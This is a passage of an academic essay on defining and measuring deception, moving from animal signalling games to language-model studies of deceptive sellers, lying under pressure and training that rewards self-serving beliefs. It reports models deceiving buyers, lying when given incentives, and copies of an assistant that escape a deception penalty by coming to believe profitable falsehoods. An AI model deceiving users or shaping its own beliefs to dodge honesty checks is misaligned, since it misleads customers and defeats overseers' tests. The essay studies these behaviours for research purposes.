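To say that credences have become more or less accurate, we need a rule that scores them against the truth. Philosophers have proposed several, and two of them have prominent defenders.

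The logarithmic rule uses only the credence in the true state. The score is minus the logarithm of that credence, here to base 2, so a credence of 1 scores 0, a credence of 1/2 scores 1 and a credence of 1/4 scores 2. The score grows without limit as the credence approaches 0.

The Brier rule uses every credence. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the credence in each state and that state's truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. Perfect credences score 0, and complete certainty in a false state scores 2. On both rules, a higher score means a less accurate belief.

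The next table scores the male's credences when the female is amphibious.

| Signal he receives | Credences | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| "Not aquatic" | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Terrestrial" | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 2.17 | 1.21 |
| "Amphibious" | (2/9, 7/9, 0) | 0.36 | 0.10 |

For the second row, the Brier score is (1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 0.5. For the third, it is (7/9)² + (7/9)² + 0², or about 1.21. Both rules distinguish between the signals that Skyrms's test groups together, because "not aquatic" makes the male's belief more accurate and "terrestrial" makes it less accurate.

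A code that contains a misleading signal can still be more informative overall. Averaged over all three types of female, the mixed code leaves males with a Brier score of 0.23 and a logarithmic score of 0.51, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for the simple code. A male who receives "terrestrial" is usually dealing with a terrestrial female. We therefore have to score a particular signal in a particular state to know whether it misled anyone.

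The two rules can give opposite results. When the hostile witness sends the seeker south, away from the object, the seeker's logarithmic score improves from 2 to 1.58, because the credence in north has risen slightly. But the Brier score gets worse, from 0.75 to 0.89, because all the remaining credence is now on one wrong direction.

### Fallis and Lewis's proposal

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the signaler. But they say that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's credences less accurate.

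They do not choose between the scoring rules, but argue that every proposed rule gives the same result for "terrestrial" from an amphibious female. The change in the male's credences can be split into two steps. The first, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), leaves his credence in the truth unchanged but puts all the rest on one falsehood. This is not an improvement on any proposed rule. The logarithmic score stays at 1.58, while the Brier score rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The second step, to (7/9, 2/9, 0), moves credence from the truth to a falsehood, which is worse on any rule.

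Skyrms could have derived a similar test from his own measure of information. As Fallis and Lewis point out, he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When one set gives the true state a probability of 1, the divergence gives the same result as the logarithmic rule. Under this test, a signal would mislead only if it lowered the probability of the true state.

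The benefit is harder to establish. The mixed code is an equilibrium and gives females the maximum payoff of 10, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that females don't use it by accident. They consider the objection that the simple code is also an equilibrium and contains no misleading signals, and reply that a large number of the game's equilibria do contain them. This shows that misleading signals are not a fluke of one example, but it doesn't show that females gain by misleading anyone, since they also get 10 under the simple code.

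Fallis and Lewis admit that they have not given a complete definition. Philosophers have not agreed on a measure of accuracy, and a signaler can benefit from a signal in several ways. Fallis and Lewis think clear cases are still easy to identify, because the different measures usually give the same result.

### Two definitions that do not measure accuracy

Godfrey-Smith suggested a definition of deception that does not depend on whether the receiver's belief becomes less accurate. On his view, some uses of a signal help maintain an arrangement between signalers and receivers, and the deceptive uses are those that would undermine it if they became more common. False praise from shopping assistants fits this definition well, since customers stop buying on an assistant's word once more than two thirds of assistants are dishonest.

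Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test. Using a signal in a given state is undermining if, as the signaler sent it more and more often in that state, the receiver would at some point do better by responding differently.

Fallis and Lewis then apply this test to the mixed code. An amphibious female who sends "terrestrial" misleads the male. But even if amphibious females always sent it, his credences would be (7/16, 9/16, 0) and the beach would still be his best choice, so this use is not undermining. An amphibious female who sends "amphibious" makes his belief more accurate. Yet if amphibious females sent that signal more than 8/9 of the time, his credence in "amphibious" would pass 0.8 and he would do better in the water, so this use is undermining. They conclude that being an undermining use is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception.

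The second half of this argument may count against their test more than against Godfrey-Smith's idea. Fallis and Lewis describe the male as no longer listening, because he would go to the water even without a signal. But he goes there because the signal has become a better guide to the female's type, and it would be odd to say that this undermines communication.

Gregory McWhirter's definition compares one signaler with the rest of the population. Receivers often know only how signalers in general use a signal. A signaler misuses the signal if a receiver who knew how that individual uses it would have higher credence in the true state and lower credence in some false one. Misuse that benefits the signaler counts as deception. For example, if most people say "I am innocent" only when they are innocent, a guilty person who says it exploits their honesty.

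Fallis and Lewis again offer a counterexample in each direction. If every female uses the mixed code, none departs from the average, so none misuses a signal, although some mislead males. Suppose instead that in some population a signal moves receivers from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One unusual signaler sends it in states 1 and 2 and never in state 3. When she sends it in state 1, a receiver who knew her habits would have credences of (1/2, 1/2, 0), so she has misused the signal. But a receiver who doesn't know her habits still moves closer to the truth.

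The first counterexample matters more for AI systems, because thousands of shops may use copies of the same model, which all behave the same way. If every copy overstates battery life equally often, no copy misuses the signal, so none is deceptive under McWhirter's definition.

### The real thing or a copy

Measuring accuracy solves the shell game but creates a problem in the firefly case. Suppose a male firefly has a credence of 0.4 that a mate is nearby, 0.1 that a predator is, and 0.5 that neither is. Mates and predators always answer him with the same flash. When he sees the flash, he rules out the last possibility, so his credences become 0.8 for a mate and 0.2 for a predator.

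If the flash came from a predator, his logarithmic score has still improved, from 3.32 to 2.32. Results like this led Fallis and Lewis to accept, in their earlier paper, that the predator does not deceive him.

Under the Brier rule, by contrast, the male's score worsens from 1.22 to 1.28. Fallis and Lewis write that nothing in their argument depends on which rule is right. That holds for the mating game, where the types are equally common, but not for this firefly. Relying on the Brier rule to show that he has been misled would still be a mistake, because its result can change with small changes in how common predators are, and whether a predator deceives its prey should not depend on that. With Davis's chances of 1/3 for a mate, 1/6 for a predator and 1/2 for nobody, his score would improve from 1.06 to 0.89.

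Mimicry is a standard example of animal deception, yet the receiver learns something true, namely that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) change their earlier answer to this problem and argue that mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. They explain how with a new account of the content of signals. A signal's content is what it means, as opposed to its effect on the receiver's probabilities.

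In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch gives one such account, which ties a signal's content to the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. If mates and predators had different flashes, the mating flash would mean that a mate is there. On this account, it already means that, so it is false when a predator sends it.

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) add false content to the definition of deception to answer Birch's objection about the smoke and carbon monoxide detector. They now define a deceptive trait as one whose function is to cause a false representational state in the receiver by partly copying something else. A representational state is any internal state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, so a firefly can have one without having concepts.

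Calling the male's state false requires a reason to interpret it as "mate" and not as "mate or predator", which would be true. Artiga and Paternotte find their view compatible with a theory that interprets a state by its function. The male's response to the flash presumably evolved because it led males to mates, so on this theory the state means "mate" and is false when a predator triggers it.

Monarch and viceroy butterflies show why Artiga and Paternotte want this distinction. The two species look alike and both taste unpleasant, so each benefits when a bird that has tried one of them avoids both. Seeing a monarch raises the bird's credence that a viceroy is there, which is misinformation on Skyrms's test. But Artiga and Paternotte see no deception, because the resemblance only keeps the bird from knowing which species it is looking at. The function of the bird's state also supports their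 view, since avoiding the butterfly is the right response to either species, whereas approaching the flash is the right response only to a mate.

Artiga and Paternotte think game theory tends to lead philosophers away from this answer. A player in a signalling game needs only payoffs and a strategy, so the standard models contain nothing that could misrepresent the world. Theorists then try to define deception by the costs, benefits and probabilities that the models do contain.

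Even when a signal's content is false, we still need to measure its effect on belief. Artiga and Paternotte note that a false forecast may only make us more confident of rain, and suggest that raising the probability of a false state might be enough. That would restore half of Skyrms's test but apply it only to what the signal means. By this test, both the male and the seeker have been misled, because the male's credence in a mate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the seeker's credence in "south" rises from 1/4 to 2/3. The male who receives "not aquatic" from an amphibious female has not been misled, because that signal's content is true. This test seems better than relying on overall accuracy alone, but it works only where we can establish what a signal means, which is usually easier for an English sentence than for a flash.

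### Scoring conversations with language models

AI researchers need a measure they can apply to thousands of conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues propose one called belief misalignment. They treat each feature under discussion as true (1) or false (0) and add up how far the listener's credences are from these values. The score is the change in this total over the conversation, divided by the number of the speaker's messages.

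Suppose a house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood, so the facts are (1, 0, 1). A buyer starts with credences of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and after three messages from the seller they are (0.2, 0.9, 0.6). Their distance from the facts has grown from 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 to 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.1. The score is (2.1 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.2, which is positive even though the buyer's belief about the neighbourhood has become more accurate.

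Abdulhai and colleagues compare belief misalignment with deceptive regret, an earlier measure of how much the listener's beliefs change in any direction. In one of their conversations, a buyer first thinks a house has all five of the features under discussion. The house has only three, and the seller truthfully corrects the buyer over three messages. Deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for this task, because the buyer's beliefs changed a lot. Belief misalignment is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.67.

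The formula has its own weaknesses. A true statement can cancel a false one. If a seller convinces an undecided buyer of one true feature and one false one, the distance stays the same and the score is 0. The Brier rule, applied to each feature, would count the buyer as worse off. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, the same false beliefs also score half as much if the seller uses twice as many messages to create them.

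The score also depends on how the listener reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues model naive listeners, who assume that what they hear is probably true. The researchers acknowledge that the score could be too low for a sceptical listener and too high for one who reads too much into a hint.

### What the experiments found

The study covers about 24,000 conversations in four tasks. In the first three, the seller wants a buyer to come to a house showing, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, and a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus. In the fourth, two players bargain over books, hats and balls, and neither knows what each item is worth to the other. The speakers were eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3.1. They are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

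Another language model judged whether each message was deceptive, which gives a second measure to compare with the belief scores.

| Task | Messages judged deceptive | Average belief-misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 36% | 0.42 |
| Nutrition | 12% | 0.41 |
| Charity | 17% | 0.51 |
| Bargaining | 40% | 0.36 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in about 26 per cent of their turns even with apparently harmless instructions. That figure matches the average of the middle column, so it reflects the judge's view of the messages, not the effect on listeners' beliefs. The two measures rank the tasks differently. Bargaining has the most messages judged deceptive but the lowest belief score. Since the belief score agreed better with human ratings, its ranking may deserve more weight.

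A score such as 0.42 is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled their results to run from 0 to 1, from a usual range of −1 to 0.5 for the house task. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer as far from the facts as before would score about 0.67. A score of 0.42 would correspond to −0.37 on the original scale, which would mean that buyers typically ended up closer to the truth. The scores can still show that one model misleads buyers more than another, but not that models mislead buyers on balance.

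Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had mixed effects. In the house task, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after. In the nutrition task, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this training discourages misinformation where accuracy helps with the task, but also makes models better at pursuing a goal that deception would serve.

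Telling the models to lie or to be honest did not reliably have the expected effect. In the bargaining task, an instruction to lie raised the score for six of the eight models, with the largest rise from 0.16 to 0.47. In the house task, it raised the score for only three, while an instruction to be honest raised it for five. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may resist the instruction to lie, and that a model trying hard to be honest may add so many caveats that it confuses the buyer. The score may also be a noisy measure of deception, affected by much else about how a conversation goes.

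They also used the score to train Llama 3 8B in the house task, rewarding it for keeping the buyer's beliefs close to the facts. They used several training methods, including two forms of reinforcement learning, REINFORCE and PPO.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Task reward | Belief-misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
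| REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6 per cent reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. The percentage depends on where the scale has its zero, but the improvement is large regardless. They say performance did not fall significantly, although the task reward dropped by about a quarter. Training on filtered conversations roughly halved the score with almost no loss of task reward.

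### The facts or the signaler's belief

Belief misalignment measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts, whereas the 2025 definition concerns how far they are from the signaler's beliefs. The two differ when the signaler is mistaken. Suppose the seller of the house sincerely believes that it is small, has a garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood, or (0, 1, 1). The buyer again moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9, 0.6). Measured against the seller's beliefs, the buyer's distance falls from 1.5 to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the score is −0.8 ÷ 3, or about −0.27. Measured against the facts, the same conversation scores 0.2, but the buyer is misinformed only because the seller shared an honest mistake.

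A signal can also move the receiver away from the signaler's belief but closer to the truth. Suppose the shopping assistant has a credence of 0.1 that the battery lasts, and it raises the customer's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. Her belief is now 0.3 further from the assistant's, but if the battery does last, it is 0.3 closer to the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid both situations by giving the seller the facts.

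Much of the research on AI deception judges the receiver's beliefs against the facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), for example, defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. This standard is easier to apply than one based on the model's beliefs, because a researcher can look up whether a house has a garage but has to infer what the model believes about it.

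*Truth and Deception* (2026) uses the signaler's belief instead. In its mathematical model, the signaler's penalty depends on the gap between what the receiver believes after a report and what the signaler expects the state to be. This makes sense if the signaler cares whether it misleads people, or if an enforcer eventually gets good evidence about the true state. If the enforcer has only the report and the usual meaning of the words, it cannot distinguish a strategic report from imprecise language. Penalties for deception then do not make communication more informative, and only a penalty for lying restrains the signaler.

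Researchers can try to find out what a language model believes when it is the signaler. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test called KnownLieBench, which first checks that an AI agent knows what a customer is entitled to, then gives the agent an incentive to deny it. Whether the lie works depends on a simulated customer, whose trust changes during the conversation.

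*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures the signaler's belief by showing models their own earlier answers in a fresh conversation, without the instructions that had produced them, and asking how far they believe each one. Two models gave average credences of 0.16 to 0.56 to answers that the researchers had flagged as deceptive, and 0.77 to 0.81 to other answers. If a model has a credence of 0.16 in its own claim and a reader has a credence of 0.8 after reading it, the gap is 0.64. But a model's credence in a finished answer may differ from what it believed while writing it.

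A model's beliefs can also change with its instructions. Smith and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini to take on the identity of Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the role. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen might not be deceptive. The same could happen to the shopping assistant. Suppose its credence that the battery will last is 0.1 when researchers test it, but 0.7 after it has read the shop's enthusiastic prompt. When the customer's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it moves further from the 0.1 that the researchers measured but closer to the 0.7 that the assistant has in the shop.

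## When the receiver's belief turns out to be true

Suppose the shopping assistant has a credence of only 0.1 that a phone's battery will last. It tells the customer that the battery will last, she believes it and buys the phone, and the battery then works for years. Under the 2025 definition, the assistant has deceived her, because her belief only has to differ from the assistant's, not be false. Most definitions of deception require a false belief, so under them the assistant either has not deceived her or has deceived her about something other than the battery.

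### Four cases and four definitions

The next table compares four versions of this sale. Each time, the assistant says that the battery will last, the customer's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the assistant earns 10 from her purchase. The versions differ in what the assistant believes and what the battery does:

- Plain lie: the assistant's credence is 0.1, and the battery fails.
- Lucky lie: the assistant's credence is 0.1, and the battery lasts.
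- Honest mistake: the assistant's credence is 0.8, and the battery fails.
- No settled belief: the assistant's opinion changes whenever someone rewords the question, and the battery fails.

Three of the definitions are familiar: Searcy and Nowicki's, the 2025 definition and the usual intentional one. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues wrote the fourth for AI agents. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the signaler must intentionally cause the receiver's decision, the receiver must have a false belief, and the signaler must not share that belief. To compare the definitions fairly, we assume that the assistant has whatever intention a definition requires, except where it believes what it says. We also assume that most assistants praise only good batteries, so praise "means" a good battery in Searcy and Nowicki's sense.

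| Case | Searcy and Nowicki | 2025 definition | Usual definition | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky lie | No | Yes | No | No |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| No settled belief | Yes | Unclear | No, but yes in Carson's version | Yes |

All four definitions count the plain lie as deception, because the customer's belief is both false and different from the assistant's. In the lucky lie her belief is true, and only the 2025 definition still counts it as deception, because the gap between her belief (0.8) and the assistant's (0.1) is the same whatever the battery does.

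The honest mistake reverses the results under Searcy and Nowicki's definition and the 2025 definition. Searcy and Nowicki's definition doesn't refer to the signaler's beliefs, so an error that happens to benefit the signaler counts as deception. It doesn't count under the 2025 definition, because the customer and the assistant believe the same thing. The usual definition also excludes it. Mahon gives the example of Steffi, who wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Many philosophers would say that she has misled him without deceiving him.

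*Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter 2016) devotes a section to "lucky errors". Its definition compares one signaler with the rest of the population, so if we apply it literally, whether an error can count as deception depends on how common the error is. An animal that mistakes branches for hawks misuses the alarm call only if it does so more often than its neighbours, because anyone who knew it was unusually nervous would take its calls less seriously. If this nervous animal then eats the food that the others leave behind, it seems to count as a deceiver, even if its calls were sincere.

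When the assistant has no settled belief, there is nothing to compare the customer's belief with under the 2025 definition. The traditional definition excludes the case because the assistant doesn't think the battery will fail. Carson's version requires only that the deceiver not believe what the other person comes to believe. Mahon illustrates this with Alyce, who puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a real but reclusive one lives. Evelyn phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. It is the fake one, but Alyce can't know that. Under Carson's version, Alyce has still deceived her.

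Language models may often lack a settled belief. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". After a few more questions, the user asks what the number was. Suppose the model always picks the most likely next word until that final answer, which it picks with some randomness. Different runs can then end in different numbers, but the model was in the same state in every run until it answered, so it cannot have chosen a different number in advance each time. Similarly, an assistant that tells a researcher that a battery is bad may have had no view until the researcher asked.

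Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *The MASK Benchmark* when they test models for lying. They ask a model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief and do not count what it says under pressure as a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that Ward and colleagues instead define belief by behavior. A system believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. An assistant that praises every battery regardless of the test results therefore does not believe that this one will last, which is enough to meet Ward's third condition.

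### Lies that come true by accident

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set during the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards ask a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he says Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him and release Ibbieta. Mahon concludes that Ibbieta lied to the guards but did not deceive them about where Gris was.

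If Ibbieta's release counts as a gain, the 2025 definition implies that he deceived the guards, even though he told them exactly where to find the man they wanted. The guards' belief differed from his, searching the cemetery was a sensible response to what they believed, and the search led to his release.

It is more natural to say that Ibbieta deceived them about himself, since they presumably thought he was telling them what he knew. According to Chisholm and Feehan, liars normally want people to believe falsely that the liar believes what he is saying, and Ibbieta succeeded in that.

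The lucky lie is similar. The customer has a true belief about the battery but a false one about the assistant, because she takes its praise as a sign that it has favourable information. This mistake contributes to the sale, since she would have been much less confident if she had known that the assistant's credence was 0.1. Kenton and colleagues report that Searcy and Nowicki allow signals to carry information about the signaler as well as about its environment. If X is "the assistant's information favours this battery", X is untrue, so even Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which otherwise excludes the lucky lie, counts it as deception.

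A receiver can also be wrong only about what the signaler believes. Mahon imagines a crime boss, Maximilian, who suspects that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. Maximilian tells Alessandro that the organisation has no informants. He does not expect Alessandro to believe this, but he wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes it. If Alessandro is an informant, the two men agree about the facts, and Alessandro is wrong only about what Maximilian thinks. The 2025 definition covers this case only if its "underlying state" can include the signaler's beliefs.

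Another option is to call the lucky lie attempted deception. Some psychologists already include attempts in their definition of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, starts from a 2004 definition by Masip Pallejá and colleagues, in which deception is a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not", to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false. The study's own definition for language models also requires a deliberate attempt and a belief that the model considers false, so the lucky lie counts as deception by that standard.

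But an attempt normally requires an intention, which a functional definition is supposed to do without. A function could replace the intention. If training preserved the assistant's false praise because it misled customers, then misleading customers is the praise's function, and the lucky lie is a case where the praise did not perform it. Even so, "attempted" suggests a failure. The word fits Ibbieta, because bad luck ruined his plan to send the guards to the wrong place, but it doesn't fit the assistant, which only needed a sale and got one.

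### Judging by belief or by the facts

The main argument for comparing the receiver's belief with the signaler's is that luck should not excuse dishonesty. Suppose the assistant sells 100 phones, believes each battery has a 0.1 chance of lasting, and is right about the odds. Ten customers gain 40 each and 90 lose 60 each, a net loss of 5,000. If deception requires the customer's belief about the battery to be false, the assistant deceived only 90 of them, even though it treated all 100 the same way and earned the same amount from each. A shop using this standard would also have to wait for batteries to fail before it could tell which messages were deceptive.

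Judging a system's statements by the facts can also confuse honesty with knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. They measured honesty by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral prompt, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. They therefore count a lie as dishonest even if it happens to be true, and an honest mistake as inaccurate rather than dishonest.

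Among 27 of the models, those with more training compute were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have made the larger models look more honest. In the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test also has no receiver, so it does not measure whether the lies would have misled anyone.

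How often the two standards give different results depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and lies on 30 per cent of them, regardless of whether its belief is right.

| Share of its beliefs that are right | Lies that are false | Lies that are true | Honest answers that are true | Honest answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 350 | 350 |
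| 90% | 270 | 30 | 630 | 70 |
| 99% | 297 | 3 | 693 | 7 |

A test that checks only whether answers are false misses lies that happen to be true and flags honest mistakes. When 90 per cent of the system's beliefs are right, the test flags 340 answers, 70 of them honest, and misses 30 lies. At 99 per cent, the two standards give almost the same results. The choice between them therefore matters most for questions the system cannot answer reliably, such as difficult forecasts.

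The argument for judging the receiver's belief against the facts is that you can't deceive someone into believing the truth. The customer whose battery lasts has a true belief about it and no complaint about her phone. The signaler's belief also seems a poor standard when the signaler is wrong, since the customer would be no better off if she shared the mistake.

The assistant's belief is the better standard for deciding whether to keep using it, because the same behaviour produces both lies that turn out to be false and lies that happen to be true. The facts matter more for deciding what the shop owes a particular customer.

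Chen and colleagues judge a single signal by what the signaler believes, but they judge sustained deception by what is true. If an assistant tells a customer ten things it believes are false in one conversation, and all ten turn out to be true, it has sent ten deceptive signals without committing sustained deception. An assistant that repeats an honest mistake ten times sends no deceptive signals, but the conversation as a whole counts as sustained deception if the mistake keeps the customer's beliefs away from the truth and increases the assistant's earnings.

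One can also judge a statement by the available evidence. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes such a definition by Christian Tarsney. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from those she would hold under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has all the relevant information available and enough time to think.

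Tarsney's definition distinguishes between two kinds of lucky lie. If every available test suggested that the battery would fail, but it lasted, the assistant's praise was deceptive even though it came true, because it moved the customer away from what the evidence supported. But if the assistant had relied on an old test and newer ones showed that the battery was good, its praise moved her towards the evidence and was not deceptive. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the assistant believes, but an honest mistake also counts as deceptive if better information was available.

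### Beliefs that suit the signaler

The misalignment condition depends on the signaler's own belief, so a system can avoid meeting it by believing whatever is profitable to say. Suppose the shop trains two copies of the assistant to sell phones. The first copy keeps its credence of 0.1 that the battery will last, but says that it will. Training raises the second copy's credence to 0.8, and it says what it believes. Under the 2025 definition, only the first copy has deceived anyone, even though both sell the same phones to the same customers, who lose the same amount of money.

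Trying to stop the deception could make this worse. If the shop deducts 4 from the reward whenever it detects a copy saying something it doesn't believe, the first copy gets 6 per sale and the second still gets 10. Further training would then favour the copy with the false belief.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems say, distinguishes between honest, truthful and undeluded systems. An honest system states only what it believes, a truthful system almost always states what is true, and an undeluded system is one for which almost everything it believes is true. The second copy is honest but neither truthful nor undeluded. The paper argues against enforcing only honesty, partly because a system may produce profitable falsehoods without contradicting its own beliefs. It therefore defines an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement that has been strongly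 selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true.

The paper also suggests a more precise version, which is to consider many situations in which the facts or the system's information were different, and ask whether the system's statements would follow the truth or its own benefit. The shop could test something similar by moving the assistant's reward from one phone to another. If the assistant then becomes less confident in the first phone's battery and more confident in the second phone's, though the test results are the same, its beliefs depend on the reward. People with self-serving biases do this to some extent, and *Truthful AI* avoids calling all of them liars. It warns that AI systems could have the same tendency to a much greater degree.

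A company can also create the problem by dividing a system into parts. *Truthful AI* compares this to a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know is false. We might say that the company has lied, even though the spokesperson has not. The shopping assistant could consist of one model that reads the battery tests and another that reads only the advertising and talks to customers. The second model believes what it says. If that model is the signaler, the misalignment condition fails, but if the whole system is the signaler, the condition may hold. The 2025 definition does not specify which of them counts as the signaler. A truthfulness standard avoids this difficulty, because a company could be accountable for any falsehood that its system as a whole could clearly have avoided.

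### Disagreement, simplification and older beliefs

The misalignment condition also covers honest disagreement. Suppose the assistant shows a customer a laboratory report on the battery, but tells her that it considers the report unreliable and that its own credence is 0.3. She is an engineer who trusts the laboratory, so her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She buys the phone and the assistant earns its 10. All three conditions hold, but it would be absurd to say that the assistant deceived her, because it told her everything it knows and what it thinks of the evidence.

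Simplified teaching raises a similar difficulty. An AI tutor tells a beginner that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle, though it knows the orbit is slightly elliptical. The beginner enjoys the lesson and renews her subscription. Her belief differs from the tutor's, so the lesson is deceptive under a literal reading of the definition. The usual definition has the same problem, because the tutor knowingly caused a strictly false belief.

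One reply is that the beginner, who used to think the Sun went round the Earth, is now much closer to the tutor's view. But she may also have become confident that the Earth's distance from the Sun never changes, which she had never thought about. Tarsney's definition helps because it applies to one question at a time. The lesson is accurate about which body goes round the other and misleading about the distance. If she only wants to know why there are years, the mistake about distance hardly matters.

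The misalignment condition itself also does not require the signal to have caused the difference between the two beliefs. Suppose a customer already has a credence of 0.8 that the battery will last, because a friend recommended the phone. The assistant, whose credence is 0.1, tells her truthfully that the phone also comes in blue, and she buys a blue one. Her belief about the battery differs from the assistant's, but the message had no effect on it. Chen and colleagues presumably want to exclude this case, since they describe the receiver as forming the belief on receiving the signal and say that deception depends on what signals cause. The condition would be clearer if it required the signal to cause the difference.

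Her credence after the signal should be compared with what it would have been if the assistant had not sent the message. Comparing it with her credence before the signal can miss the message's effect. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 and is about to open a page of test results that would lower it to 0.2. The assistant tells her not to bother because the battery is fine, so she doesn't look. Her credence stays at 0.8, but without the message it would have fallen to 0.2.

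### Repairing the condition

The simplest change would be to require that the receiver's belief be both false and different from the signaler's. A broader condition would require only one of the two. A third option is to require that the signal leave the receiver's belief further from the signaler's than it would have been without the signal.

The next table shows how these changes work on the earlier cases and a new one, the partial admission. In that case, an advertisement has given the customer a credence of 0.95 that the battery will last. The assistant, whose credence is 0.1, admits that a few of these batteries fail, which lowers the customer's credence to 0.7. She still buys the phone, although an honest answer would have lost the sale. In the table, a credence above 0.5 that the battery will last counts as a false belief if the battery fails.

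| Case | Current condition | Require both | Accept either | Signal moves her away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky lie | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake or convenient belief | No | No | Yes | No |
| No settled belief, battery fails | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Wary customer, honest assistant, battery lasts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open disagreement, battery lasts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
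| Friend's recommendation, battery fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial admission, battery fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Berger's definition of strategic deception requires the deceiver to cause a false belief or prevent a true one, and to believe the opposite of the falsehood itself. The deceiver must also want the receiver to be wrong and expect its behaviour to have that effect. These requirements are less demanding than they sound, because Berger counts any state that guides behaviour in the right way as a belief or desire, so that even a thermostat has beliefs and desires, though only about very little.

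This suits Berger's aim of identifying the sophisticated forms of deception that could lead to large-scale harm. Berger criticises Tarsney's definition, and a similar one by Leonard Dung, for including simpler and less dangerous forms. But Berger's definition excludes the lucky lie, as well as systems with convenient beliefs or no settled belief.

Requiring both standards does not fully solve the problem of open disagreement either. If the engineer's battery fails, her belief is both false and different from the assistant's, so an assistant that openly stated its doubts would count as deceptive. Berger's definition avoids this only because it also requires the assistant to want her to believe the falsehood.

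Accepting either standard keeps all the dishonest cases but also includes every mistake or disagreement that benefits the signaler. The gain condition would then have to separate deception from error almost on its own, and it is too broad to do that.

The best of these changes is to require that the signal move the receiver away from the signaler's belief. The definition then still counts the lucky lie as deception, but excludes the friend's recommendation and the wary customer, whose credence rose only to 0.67 when an honest assistant was certain. However, it misses the partial admission, in which the assistant brought the customer closer to its own belief but stopped before she was close enough to change her mind. It also still counts open disagreement as deception.

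The definitions by Carson and by Ward and colleagues offer a way to handle the assistant that has no settled belief, because they require only that the signaler not share the receiver's belief. An assistant with no view on whether the battery will last can therefore deceive a customer by persuading her that it will.

To exclude open disagreement, the definition also needs to require that the receiver be wrong about what the signaler thinks. The engineer knows the assistant's opinion, so the assistant has not deceived her. The customer in the lucky lie does not know what the signaler thinks, so that case would still count as deception. But this requirement would also exclude receivers that have no beliefs about the signaler's beliefs, such as a program that grades code and probably fireflies.

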